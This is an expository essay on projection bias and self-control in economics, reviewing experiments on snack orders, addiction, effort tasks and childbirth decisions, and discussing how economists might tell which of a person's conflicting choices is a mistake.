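Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered a free snack, to arrive in a week, to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The healthy choices were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. Half of the employees ordered just after lunch, and half ordered late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some knew when they ordered that the snack would come after lunch, and others knew it would come late in the afternoon. A week later, the researchers came back and unexpectedly let everyone choose again.

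| State when ordering | State when eating | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Chose one a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

(The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Counts of people in the same paper give 54 and 44 percent instead of 56 and 42, a difference of one person in each group of 50. The last column follows from those counts.)

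Expecting to be hungry when the snack arrived raised unhealthy orders by an average of 33 points (36 among people who were hungry when they ordered and 30 among those who were satisfied). Being hungry when ordering raised them by an average of 19 points (22 for snacks people expected to eat hungry and 16 for snacks they expected to eat satisfied). With only 200 people, the true effect of ordering hungry could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 32 points.

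The increase from 26 to 56 percent is good evidence that hunger changes how much people value a snack. Nobody in those two groups was hungry when ordering, so hunger could not have distracted them or made them forget their health. They still ordered more chocolate and crisps for a time when they would be hungry. However, the researchers inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it, and people may like chocolate late in the afternoon for other reasons, such as tiredness.

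That objection doesn't apply to the 19-point effect of the decision state, because the comparison is between snacks that people would eat at the same time of day. Random error doesn't explain the effect well either. Being hungry when ordering moved the unhealthy share from 56 to 78 percent, away from half, but also from 26 to 42 percent, towards half. A change in precision can't do both if the noise is symmetric. The argument is not conclusive, because in groups this small the rise from 26 to 42 percent could be due to chance.

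Projection bias fits better, because it predicts that the orders of people choosing for a different state will fall between those of the two groups whose state stays the same. Those two groups were 52 points apart. Satisfied people ordering for a hungry afternoon were 22 points below the group that was hungry both times, and hungry people ordering for after lunch were 16 points above the group that was satisfied both times. If orders rise in proportion to the value people expect, these gaps imply that α, the strength of the bias, is 0.42 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. Read and van Leeuwen found no significant difference between the two directions.

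Inattention could also contribute. Someone who is hungry when she orders may overlook the health effects of chocolate, even if she correctly predicts how hungry she will be next week. A hungry person at the counter might make the same mistake. Whether the cause is inattention or a wrong forecast, her hunger when ordering would affect her choice without changing how much she will enjoy the snack.

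### Why the second choice doesn't measure the bias

Comparing what people ordered with what they chose a week later does not isolate projection bias. Among people who were not hungry either time, the share of unhealthy choices rose from 26 to 70 percent. Projection bias cannot explain that rise, because these people could predict their later appetite correctly by assuming it would match their current one.

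According to Read and van Leeuwen, people who choose a healthy snack in advance may switch to an unhealthy one when they are about to eat because they give extra weight to immediate pleasure. Suppose an apple gives 25 points of pleasure when eaten and 200 points of later benefit, while a chocolate bar gives 100 of each. If people halve the value of anything that isn't immediate, the apple is worth 125 points today and the chocolate 150. A week in advance, they halve everything, so the apple is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100. They will order the apple and then switch to chocolate when the day comes, even if their hunger hasn't changed.

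Comparing an order made when satisfied with an immediate choice made when hungry would mix the effect of hunger with the effect of choosing ahead. Read and van Leeuwen avoid this by comparing only orders, all made a week ahead.

### Did they mispredict their tastes or disapprove of them?

Someone who is full and orders an apple for an afternoon when she will be hungry may foresee what she will want then and disapprove of it. Krügel and Uhl call this a sympathy gap, in contrast to an empathy gap, where she can't imagine her later appetite. They argue that earlier experiments on projection bias cannot rule out a sympathy gap, because none of them let people make their orders binding. Someone who only wanted to satisfy her later tastes would have no reason to bind herself, and would have a reason not to if she were unsure of those tastes.

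This explanation is plausible for people who ordered fruit when satisfied. It is less natural for those who, when hungry, ordered chocolate to eat after lunch, because it means they deliberately overruled a later wish for fruit. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people may disapprove of sweets less when hungry, regardless of when they will eat them. That would account for both results, but overestimating one's later appetite seems a more ordinary reason for ordering too much.

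An experiment by Sayette and colleagues, which Krügel and Uhl describe, shows why such choices are hard to interpret. Smokers said how much money they would need to delay a cigarette by five minutes in a later session, when they would have gone at least 12 hours without smoking. Those who had smoked as usual before answering asked for less than those already craving a cigarette, and they revised their answers more in the later session. Yet both groups predicted about equally well how strong their urge to smoke would be.

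Krügel and Uhl think this may mean that the satisfied smokers understood their later craving and disagreed with it. But a smoker may correctly predict that her urge will be 9 out of 10 without appreciating how much she would then pay to relieve it. So the smokers' accurate predictions are compatible with either explanation.

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that people being treated for heroin addiction gave similar answers. Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 13 people taking buprenorphine, a substitute for heroin, for eight weeks. The participants chose between various amounts of money and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They made some choices just before a regular dose, when craving the drug, and others just after it. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when craving and $35 when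 satisfied.

The patients would receive the dose in the same state in both cases, so the 25-dollar difference is an effect of the state in which they chose. When they chose while craving and could have the extra dose at once, its median value was 75 dollars. According to Jarrett, the researchers think satisfied addicts underestimate how being without the drug will affect them. People with a history of heroin addiction had probably experienced such craving before. But 13 people is a small sample, and a patient who has just had her medicine may also disapprove of wanting more.

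### Betting on one's own choice

Köszegi and Rabin propose a way to find out what a person expects to choose, rather than what she wishes she would choose. Suppose that on Monday the canteen asks the woman to name either an appetizer or an entree, and promises her 5 cents if she takes that dish on Tuesday. If she expects to take the entree but wishes she would take the appetizer, she should still name the entree to win the money.

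The method requires that 5 cents be too little to change which dish she takes, which an economist can check by comparing her choices with and without the payment. It also requires that she would rather have the money attached to a dish she takes than to one she leaves. Köszegi and Rabin say that every kind of preference they know of meets this second condition, including the preferences of people who suffer from being tempted by a dish they don't take.

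Suppose that on Tuesday she always takes the entree if she is hungry and the appetizer if she is full. On Monday she knows whether she will be hungry or full on Tuesday, yet she bets on the entree if she is hungry that Monday and on the appetizer if she is full. She loses every time her state changes. Disapproval of her later choice can't explain this, because someone who foresaw the choice and merely disapproved of it would have won. So if her later choice is predictable, one can answer Krügel and Uhl's objection with a small bet.

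Köszegi and Rabin also describe a version for cases in which the economist can't observe anyone's state. Suppose a canteen sells 20 equally popular dishes. Customers can name a dish in advance, gaining 10 cents if they later choose it and losing 10 cents if they choose another, or they can decline to bet. If everyone bets but people choose the dish they named only 5 percent of the time, they lose an average of 9 cents each. They were evidently confident about what they would want, but they were wrong. Projection bias would explain both the confidence and the losses if people named the dish they wanted at the time and their later tastes were largely unrelated to that choice.

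The bets can fail when her later choice is uncertain and she has trouble with self-control. Köszegi and Rabin imagine someone who watches television 75 percent of the time when she could exercise, yet bets that she will exercise. She may be betting to give herself an incentive. Suppose a 1-dollar bet would raise her rate of exercise from 25 to 35 percent. Her expected winnings are then 35 cents, compared with at least 75 cents if she bet on television. But if she now values each extra session at 10 dollars, the added exercise is worth a dollar on average, so the bet is a good one.

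A smaller bet would not necessarily help. A 10-cent bet might raise her rate of exercise by only about one percentage point, but the winnings she gives up would also be a tenth as large. Köszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

They think projection bias is still detectable when choices are uncertain. They see no self-control problem that would make a person want to commit to one thing when hungry and another when full, for the same later occasion. But Krügel and Uhl describe almost exactly this when they suggest that hunger makes people disapprove less of sweets in general. If they are right, a satisfied person might bet on fruit to encourage herself to eat it, while a hungry person might not want that encouragement. The bets would be difficult to use with the Amsterdam snacks, because 70 percent of the people who were satisfied both times ended up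 choosing an unhealthy snack, and each of them may have been unsure beforehand what she would choose.

### Measuring both states with the same rod

A losing bet shows that a person was wrong about her later choice, but not how much she values each option. To learn that, Köszegi and Rabin start with the choices she makes in a state for that same state. From enough of these, including choices between gambles, an economist can recover her utility function for each state, apart from its zero point and unit. This function is written u(·, s), where s is the state and the dot stands for whatever she might consume.

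This step assumes that, for every state she might be in, there is some state in which she correctly understands what she wants in the first. For projection bias, it is natural to assume that a hungry person knows what food is worth to a hungry person. Köszegi and Rabin accept that this may not hold for impulsive consumption, which people may judge better when the impulse has passed. The results depend heavily on the assumption. If hunger makes the woman forget that the soup is salty, she will choose like someone who doesn't mind salt, and the method will yield that person's utility function instead of hers.

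To compare the two states, the economist also needs a numeraire, a good whose value does not depend on the state. Köszegi and Rabin suggest retirement savings, because today's hunger should hardly affect what a dollar will be worth to the woman in old age. Suppose she would give up these amounts of savings for each dish, when asked in the state in which she would eat it.

| | Appetizer | Entree |
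|---|---|---|
| When hungry | $7 | $12 |
| When full | $2 | $5 |

A friend can bring her either an appetizer on a day when she is hungry or an entree on a day when she is full. If a dollar of savings is worth the same to her on both days, the appetizer does her more good, worth 7 dollars compared with 5 for the entree.

If her forecasts lie halfway between her present tastes and her later ones, asking her to choose between the appetizer and the entree would give the wrong answer. When she is hungry, she values the entree on the full day at 8.50 dollars and prefers it to the appetizer. When she is full, she values the appetizer on the hungry day at only 4.50 dollars and again prefers the entree. She makes the same wrong choice in both states, so an economist who took her consistency as a sign of good judgement would be misled.

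The numeraire thus provides a common unit, which her separate choices in each state do not. It does not measure whether she is happier on hungry days, so we can use it to settle trade-offs between states only if she can't affect which state she will be in.

Savings may not be a steady measure, though. A very hungry person may think less about her old age, and if she values savings at half their proper worth, she will offer 14 dollars for the appetizer instead of 7. This may not happen if Loewenstein is right that hunger makes people short-sighted only about food, but a researcher would want to check.

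One check is whether the state also changes what people will pay for unrelated goods. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, researchers offered foods and consumer goods to people in treatment for opioid addiction, both shortly after their medication and about a day later. When participants craved opioids more, they would pay more for items related to their drug use, but not for other items they found equally desirable. The increase was larger for larger quantities of the drug-related items.

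If craving had made money less valuable, participants should have offered more for everything. They did not, which supports using money to measure value in that setting. But the same result would appear if money and all the unrelated goods had lost value together while the drug-related items kept theirs. Loewenstein's account of how attention narrows makes this a real possibility.

### Do people just lack information?

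Inexperience could also explain why people's state when they choose affects what they choose for later. Someone who has never done a tiring job may use her present tiredness to guess how she will feel later, because she has little other evidence. Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, designed an experiment to distinguish this from a projection bias that persists however much experience people have.

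In each of two online sessions, two days apart, 430 people had to count the zeros in ten large grids of zeros and ones. After a two-minute rest, they might be offered one more grid for extra pay. In the first session, they said how much pay they would need for an extra grid later that day and for one at the end of the second session. Half answered after the first grid, when they were fresh, and half after the ninth, when they were tired. Everyone would do all ten grids and rest before any extra one, so how tired they were when they answered should not have affected how unpleasant the extra work would be.

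| State when answering | Pay for an extra grid that day | Pay for one in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 34.6 pence | 34.1 pence |
| Tired | 44.1 pence | 38.4 pence |

The difference for work on the same day is clear, but the evidence for the 4-pence difference for work in two days is weak. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least that large in the expected direction about 8 percent of the time.

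Economists often use such answers to measure patience, inferring that a person who asks for less pay to do unpleasant work later gives later unpleasantness less weight. Zhang shows how far this inference can go wrong when it ignores people's states. Someone who compares the pay tired people ask for work that day with the pay fresh people ask for work in two days will conclude that people give the later work 77 percent of the weight they give work today. Comparing fresh people's pay for work that day with tired people's pay for work in two days gives 111 percent for the same delay.

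That 44 percent is an upper limit, because it comes from deliberately mixing the two groups in the most misleading ways. Answers from fresh people alone give about 98 percent, and answers from tired people alone give about 87 percent. The more general danger is that economists usually observe people in whatever state they happen to be in when they decide.

For example, suppose exercise this year will give a woman 10 points of benefit next year if she is ill then and 2 if she is well, and each is equally likely. The true average benefit is 6 points. With α at 0.4, she expects 4.4 points if she is well now, so she will seem to count the future at 73 percent of its value. If she is ill now, she expects 7.6 points and will seem to count it at 127 percent. Yet she may care equally about both years.

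Careless answers could also have raised the tired group's average. Participants could ask for anything from nothing to 1 pound, so random answers would pull the average towards 50 pence. But random answers would produce the figures in the table only if tired people gave them about 60 percent of the time for work that day and about 27 percent for work two days later, even though they answered both questions at the same point in the session. Zhang also found that the two groups spent similar amounts of time on their answers, made similar numbers of counting errors, and did not differ significantly in how spread out their answers were.

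In the second session, participants again said how much they would need for an extra grid later that day. The people who answered late in the session were still much more tired than the others, but they no longer asked for more. On average they asked for about 1 penny less, although a real gap of up to about 5 pence in the original direction remains possible. Carelessness should have continued as long as the tiredness did, so this is further evidence against it.

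Zhang concludes that people in the first session mainly lacked information about how tired they would feel after the rest. In that session, tired people predicted more tiredness during the extra grid than fresh people did, but in the second session the two groups' predictions were about the same. The tired group's pay demands also fell in the second session, which counts against the explanation that they first asked for more because they had learned from nine grids how dull the work was. If that were the reason, everyone should have asked for high pay in the second session.

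Answers to a survey question complicate this conclusion. As a rough measure of projection, Zhang asked people whether they usually underestimate how well they adapt to changes in their lives. In the second session, people who scored above the median still asked for about 5 pence more when tired, while the others asked for about 8 pence less. A bias that persists despite experience would explain the increase but not the decrease, so the pattern may be partly chance.

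Inexperience is a reasonable explanation when people count zeros in a grid for the first time, but it is much less convincing when office workers choose a snack, because they have been hungry and full almost every day of their lives. Read and van Leeuwen deliberately studied a situation as ordinary as a trip to a snack machine and still found a substantial effect.

Krügel and Uhl draw a different conclusion from familiarity. If the woman orders salad when full and is disappointed at lunch the next day, she should remember this the next time she orders. She could repeat the same honest mistake only if she kept forgetting how it turned out, so they suspect that many repeated choices of this kind reflect disapproval instead. This is a fair challenge to projection bias in daily life, but they assume that people notice why a lunch disappointed them. A diner may blame the salad when she was disappointed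 because she had ordered it on a full stomach.

### Learning about a product in an unusual state

People can also misjudge a product because of the state they were in when they tried it. Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, call this attribution bias. Their example is someone who is very hungry when she first tries a restaurant and later remembers its mediocre food as excellent. In one experiment, they randomly varied how thirsty people were before tasting a new drink. They also used data on thousands of visitors to an amusement park to test whether good weather on the last visit made people more likely to return. They conclude that in both cases people partly credited the product with what their temporary state had contributed.

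Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch describe a similar mistake about surprise. A diner who has an unexpectedly good meal at a modest restaurant may not realise that part of her pleasure came from the surprise, and so may think the food was better than it was.

Suppose a new soup is worth 8 points to the woman when she is very hungry and 4 when she is not, and she first tries it when very hungry. If she allows for only half of the difference hunger made, she will expect 6 points from it on an ordinary day. She may then choose it over a salad worth 5, and will keep doing so until she has eaten the soup often enough to correct her impression. She makes this mistake even though she is now in the same state when she chooses as when she eats.

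A thirsty taster may also have learned how good the drink tastes when she is thirsty, and it makes sense for her to give that more weight if she expects to be thirsty the next time she buys it. To tell this apart from a mistake, researchers need to vary people's thirst at the first tasting, then hold it fixed, at a level people can foresee, when they buy and consume the drink again.

This adds another requirement to experiments that vary the decision state and the consumption state. If most people first tried chocolate bars when hungry and fruit after a meal, they might overrate chocolate. Comparing the four groups would not reveal this error, because it would raise chocolate orders in all of them.

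## When calm and aroused choices conflict, which one is the mistake?

Experiments can show that people choose one thing when calm and another when hungry, in pain or aroused, even for the same occasion, but that difference alone doesn't show which choice was wrong. Köszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who expects to give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose to if she had to decide before labour, but asks for one when labour comes.

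A woman who planned to give birth without anaesthetic but asks for it during labour may have failed to appreciate how bad the pain would be, which is projection bias. In that case her plan was the mistake, and she is right to ask. Or she may have a self-control problem, where she would still like to give birth without anaesthetic but can't go through with it once the pain is immediate. In that case her plan was right, and the best policy would be to hold her to it.

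The same behaviour can lead to opposite verdicts about which choice was the mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving birth without an anaesthetic would give a woman 7 points of lasting satisfaction, but the pain would take away 10. Beforehand, she imagines only half of the pain, so she expects to gain 2 points. In labour, she realises that she would lose 3, and she asks for the anaesthetic.

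Now suppose the pain will subtract only 5 points and she foresees this correctly, but she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. Beforehand, she halves both values, and 3.5 points of satisfaction outweigh 2.5 of pain. In labour, she halves only the satisfaction, so 5 points of pain outweigh 3.5, and she again asks for the anaesthetic. If a midwife held her to her plan, the woman would be 3 points worse off in the first case and 2 points better off in the second.

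A bet on the woman's own choice would not tell the midwife which explanation is right, because under both the woman expected to go without the anaesthetic and would lose the bet. But Köszegi and Rabin think economists can look for other predictions on which the two explanations differ. For example, the midwife could ask her during labour whether she wants pain relief in two hours' time, when she will still be in labour. If she had underestimated the pain, she now knows better and will say yes, whereas if her problem is self-control, she will want relief now but plan to manage without it later. The test is imperfect, because severe pain may make her say yes to any offer of relief.

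### What the arousal experiment shows

In *The heat of the moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) assigned students to a state of sexual arousal or a neutral state. They asked the students how appealing they found various sexual activities, whether they would do morally questionable things to obtain sex, and whether they would have unsafe sex when aroused. Arousal strongly affected all three kinds of answer.

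Ariely and Loewenstein reason that students who understood the influence of arousal could have corrected for it. A calm student could have adjusted his answers about situations where he expected to be aroused, and an aroused student could have allowed for his present state. The gap between the two groups' answers therefore suggests that many students did not understand this influence.

The aroused students' answers may be a better guide to what people do when they are aroused, but that doesn't make the choices they describe better decisions. A student can correctly predict that he will have unsafe sex and still be making a mistake when he does. Some of the questions also concerned behaviour that could harm someone else, and how much a person wants to do it doesn't settle whether he should.

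The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Love on the Brain*, a later thesis that studied women as well as men, found that arousal influenced sexual decisions less than in the original experiment.

### Does changing an order reveal a mistake?

Researchers often look for self-control problems by letting people revise a plan. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, did this with 389 customers of two grocery stores in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers, who did not know they were in an experiment, chose a bundle from 20 foods for free delivery a week later. When the delivery came, the driver unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items.

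Forty-six percent of the customers exchanged at least one item. Their final bundles had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. One interpretation is that these customers had sensible plans and then gave in to temptation.

In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (working paper 2021, published 2026), Strack and Taubinsky show why this doesn't follow. A person may learn something between the order and the delivery, such as how hungry she is, and sensibly change her mind. Such changes can go in one direction more often than the other.

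Their example uses figures close to the overall results of the Amsterdam snack experiment, in which about half of the employees ordered a healthy snack but only about a fifth chose one a week later. Suppose that on any given day people have a 20 percent chance of feeling so full that they value the healthy snack 5 points more than the unhealthy one. Otherwise, they value the unhealthy one 1 point more. Someone who orders without knowing how she will feel should choose the healthy snack, because it is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points on average.

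Now suppose 38 percent of people don't know how they will feel and the rest do. Everyone in the first group orders the healthy snack, and so does a fifth of the second, which makes about 50 percent. On the day, only 20 percent still want it. About 30 percent of people switch from healthy to unhealthy and nobody switches the other way, even though everyone has planned and chosen perfectly.

The healthy snack works like insurance here. People order it because they would be very sorry not to have it on the rare days when they want it. In general, if f is the chance that a person will prefer the apple, G is how much better the apple is when she does, and g is how much better the chocolate is when she doesn't, she should order the apple whenever

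f × G > (1 − f) × g.

However small f is, a large enough G satisfies this. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, with two options, revisions rule out a consistent planner only if the person orders one option and then always prefers the other. They extend the result to choices along a scale, such as how much work to do today, as long as each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it.

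The proof allows G to be as large as necessary, but the size it needs is not always believable. Among the Amsterdam employees who were satisfied both times, 30 percent chose a healthy snack on the day. Suppose they all had the same chance of wanting a healthy snack. Then those who ordered fruit before knowing how they would feel must have expected to like it, on days when they wanted fruit, at least 2.3 times as much as they liked chocolate on days when they wanted chocolate. That is plausible. If only 1 percent had wanted fruit on the day, the ratio would have had to be at least 99, and temptation would have been a better explanation.

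Estimates of how strongly people favour the present can also depend heavily on what researchers assume about learning. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who plans to split a job equally between two dates but ends up doing an average of 45 percent of it on the first. Researchers usually estimate β, the weight she gives to later effort compared with effort now. A β of 1 means she treats them equally, and a lower β means she favours the present. The same data give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what researchers assume about when she learns how unpleasant the work will be, how that unpleasantness varies and how quickly it rises with effort.

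Some evidence suggests that passing changes in taste or circumstances matter in practice. Sadoff and colleagues measured twice how far people switched towards less healthy food, and the two measurements correlated at only 0.2 to 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people therefore explain 4 to 11 percent of the variation in switching. Some of the rest may be noise. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, studied choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. About half of the people who changed their minds over time did not show the extra impatience about immediate rewards that economists usually use to explain such changes.

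### Putting a price on the change of mind

Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking people how much money they would give up for the option they prefer, both in advance and on the day. The money should come later, as retirement savings do, so that hunger doesn't affect its value.

Suppose a woman would pay 1 dollar in advance to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 20 percent chance that she would pay 5 dollars to get the healthy one, and an 80 percent chance that she would pay 1 dollar to get the unhealthy one. On average, the healthy snack is worth only 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20 dollars more to her. Someone who planned correctly and consistently would have offered 20 cents in advance, not a dollar. Her choices alone, without the dollar amounts, could not have shown this inconsistency, because they fit a consistent planner who likes the healthy snack a little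 more on average.

The 80-cent difference shows that she made a mistake, but not whether she made it in advance or on the day. She may have been too optimistic in advance about how much she would enjoy the healthy snack, or she may be too impatient on the day. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of a consistent planner excludes both errors. So a price can separate ordinary changes of taste from a real conflict between the two states, but the midwife still can't determine which of the pregnant woman's choices is the mistake.

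### Does wanting to be bound settle it?

Someone who asks in advance to give up the chance to change her mind seems to regard the later choice as the mistake. Sadoff and colleagues offered their customers this option in later weeks, and 53 percent took it. But only 44 percent of those who had exchanged food in the first week took it, compared with 60 percent of those who had not.

Sadoff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people with the greatest self-control problems are the least aware of them. That may be right, but people whose appetites vary from week to week would also tend to exchange more food and to keep the option to exchange. The figures also imply that about three in five of those who gave up the option had exchanged nothing when they had the chance. Someone who expects to keep her order anyway loses nothing by committing to it, so her commitment is weak evidence that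 she fears temptation.

A commitment also shows only what the person wants when she makes it. The pregnant woman might choose a birth centre that doesn't offer anaesthetics because she knows she would give in at a hospital. Or she might underestimate the pain, think she won't need an anaesthetic, and choose the centre because it is close to home. Her choice would be wise in the first case but could be a mistake in the second.

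The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offer an explanation of commitment that treats no choice as a mistake. As Kőszegi and Rabin describe their theory, a person may prefer a shop that sells only apples to one that also sells candy because she finds temptation unpleasant, even if she would resist the candy. If she chooses the shop with both, Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that she is at least as well off there as in the apple-only shop.

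This lets an economist draw a conclusion from observable choices without deciding whether the calm or the tempted person is the real one. But it depends on an assumption that choices can't test. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who would be happier without candy nearby but would feel weak and humiliated if she got rid of it herself. She always keeps the candy, yet would be glad if someone else took it away. They add that a person who wrongly expects to resist the candy would behave the same way. So an economist can't safely infer that people who refuse to bind themselves don't need to.

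### Letting people correct themselves

Perhaps the person herself should decide, after seeing both of her choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried this with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between lotteries. They first asked participants whether they wanted rules of consistent choice to decide for them. Under one rule, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A over C. On average, about 85 percent wanted each rule. The participants then made their own choices, which often broke the rules they had accepted.

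Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants these conflicts and let them change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of the 468 conflicts, gave up the rule and kept their choices in 13 percent, and left both unchanged in 37 percent.

Some participants may simply have been trying to please the experimenters. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered rules that made little sense, such as one that would give the person in the example C over A. Only about a tenth of participants wanted these rules. When their choices conflicted with such a rule, they more often gave up the rule (35 percent) than changed their choices to fit it (20 percent). The 20 percent suggests that some people will change a choice to fit almost any rule they have accepted.

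When people leave a conflict between a choice and a rule unresolved, that is weak evidence that the choice was right. The most popular rule was to take a lottery if, for any given amount, it offers a better chance of winning more than that. Ninety percent of participants wanted to follow this rule, but they left 49 percent of their violations in place. Some may not have understood the conflict, and others may have been tired of revising.

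Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as closer to what people want because people have more information when they make them. This is reasonable for lotteries, since nothing suggests that the participants' tastes changed during the hour. It is less reasonable when people revise a choice after hunger or pain has passed, because their tastes may have changed too. Suppose the woman at the canteen orders the salty soup when hungry and says after lunch that she should have had the salad. She may have remembered the salt, but she is also no longer hungry. Likewise, a new mother who wishes she had refused the anaesthetic is no longer in pain.

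A better test would ask some people to review their choices while they are still in the state and others after it has passed. Suppose a researcher reminds customers about the salt in the soup. Of those who are still hungry, 40 percent switch to salad, and of those who have just had a snack, 70 percent switch. The 40 percent probably include many who had forgotten the salt. The additional 30 percent might be people whose hunger had stopped them from taking the reminder seriously, or people who had good reason to want soup until the snack made them less hungry. The researcher should also try a reminder that favours the soup, such as how filling it is, to see how many people switch in response to any suggestion.

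### Evidence that someone misunderstood

An outsider can also look for evidence that a person misunderstood her options. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of doing this. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to work out what best serves those goals, would choose differently. An improvable choice is not always a mistake, because a quick rule of thumb may be worth using if it saves enough effort.

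Their experiments covered more than 74,000 decisions by over 4,000 people. In a typical task, a participant might choose between $14 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $30. A matching task without risk offered $14 or "0.5 × 30" dollars, both for certain. The second amount is $15, so anyone who wants more money should take it.

The first method is to check whether people understand the options. Just before choosing, participants filled in tables showing the chance and size of each payment, and in the risky tasks they got 11 percent of the tables wrong. In the simpler risky tasks, which had one certain option, they took the safe option 75 percent of the time when their tables were right and 67 percent when the tables were wrong. Misunderstanding the options therefore doesn't explain why people were cautious. But in the tasks without risk, the method missed a substantial share of the plainly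 wrong choices.

The other two methods are meant to catch more mistakes. One treats low confidence as a sign of a poor choice. The other looks for the same pattern of choices in a task with a right answer, and treats the pattern as an error in both tasks if it appears there. The two methods gave opposite results on the same data. Low confidence implied that a lack of caution about small risks was an error, while the comparison between tasks implied that caution was the error.

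Bernheim and colleagues found serious problems with both. People often said they lacked confidence because they didn't know whether a gamble would pay off or because they liked both options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen badly. Much of the similarity between the tasks came from people who thought the tasks without risk were risky, and it was much weaker when participants understood the difference.

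This matters when researchers studying bodily states use tasks with a right answer to interpret other choices. Even if sleepy people make the same kind of mistake in a bean-counting task as in choosing lunch, they may have misunderstood the counting task for a reason unrelated to lunch.

Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that anyone can prove an error in a person's basic judgement of what matters. Their example is the claim that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. A researcher could support this claim by showing that the drinkers forgot about their health, underestimated the risks or didn't understand what illness would be like. But these are all failures to understand the consequences. If a drinker fully understands the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact can show that she is wrong.

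The same line separates forgetting the salt in the soup from not caring about it. A researcher can ask the hungry woman what is in the soup and what her doctor told her, and has good reason to disregard her order only if she has forgotten. (Asking may also remind her, so the researcher should ask only some customers before they order and compare their orders with the others'.)

People do not always understand more when they are calm. A woman who has never given birth may know all the medical facts but not what the pain is like. Once in labour, she knows about the pain but may not be thinking about how she will feel next month. The same test could therefore count against the plan she made before labour, the request she makes during it, or both.

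### When the choices cancel out

Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists should use all of a person's choices to judge which options are better for her, except where outside evidence, such as psychology or brain research, shows that she processed a decision badly. The evidence for the hot mode in their model of addiction is meant to be of this kind. One option then counts as better than another only if her remaining choices don't conflict over the two.

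This cautious rule prevents an adviser from discarding choices merely because he disapproves of them. But it doesn't settle which option is better when calm and aroused choices conflict and there is no such evidence. The pregnant woman chooses against the anaesthetic when calm and for it when in pain, so under this rule neither option counts as better for her.

Sadoff and colleagues tried to make progress on this question by using the choices that people didn't change. They estimated how much each customer valued features of food, such as being a fruit or vegetable, in three ways: from her advance choices, from her choices on the day, and from only the foods she never exchanged. For example, if a customer always kept her apples and never wanted crisps, the last estimate would count swapping a pear for biscuits as a loss.

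For the typical customer who exchanged food, doing so lowered her utility by about 5 percent when measured by her advance choices and raised it by about as much when measured by her choices on the day. When measured by the foods they never exchanged, half of these customers were worse off for exchanging. Even if one accepts this last measure as the way to settle the conflict, it does not support a general rule that the earlier choice is right.

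Sadoff and colleagues used the estimates to compare policies. Making all customers keep their advance orders would affect about 45 percent of them. It would harm about 15 percent of all customers judging by their advance choices, and about 30 percent judging by their choices on the day. Applying the rule only to customers who seemed worse off by the third estimate would affect about 20 percent and harm between 0.2 and 7 percent.

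The low rate of harm is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the method. The third estimate shares choices with the other two, so it would tend to agree with both. The method also assumes that a customer's firm choices about apples show what she wants when she wavers about pears. She may have wavered for a good reason, such as having eaten pears all week.

### How did it feel?

One could also ask people how they feel after choosing. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that economists need such evidence because what matters for policy is how different situations affect well-being. They write H(X) for a person's happiness when she chooses from the set of options X. A canteen could estimate this by taking orders in advance, letting customers change them only on randomly chosen days, and later asking how satisfied they were.

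If customers were happier on the days when they couldn't change their orders, the canteen would have a reason to make orders final, even without knowing which changes were mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that anyone could identify the mistakes, because no data can show how happy a person would have been if she had chosen differently from the same options. They also doubt that identifying them matters much for policy.

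The result could still depend on when the canteen asks. A woman who gives birth without an anaesthetic may be miserable for ten hours and proud for years. Researchers who asked her during labour would conclude that she should have had the anaesthetic, but if they asked a year later, they might conclude the opposite. Someone has to decide how much the hours of misery should count against the years of pride, and the woman herself weighed them differently before labour and during it.

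Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, propose using people's choices to decide how much each feeling should count. They asked participants what they expected to feel, including guilt, if they divided money with another person in various ways. From the choices, they estimated how much weight the participants gave each feeling. Other feelings helped to predict choices even after ratings of happiness and satisfaction were taken into account.

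They also found that people were better off when a computer chose a given division of the money than when they chose the same division themselves, especially if it was unequal. Someone may share her money to avoid feeling guilty, yet prefer that a computer give her all of it. By the same reasoning, a woman in labour might feel she had failed if she asked for an anaesthetic, but be relieved if a doctor decided she needed one.

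This method works well when people's choices reflect how much each feeling matters to them. When a state changes those choices, the researchers still face the original problem of deciding which ones to use. Choices made before labour would give pain a low weight, and choices made during labour would give it a high one.

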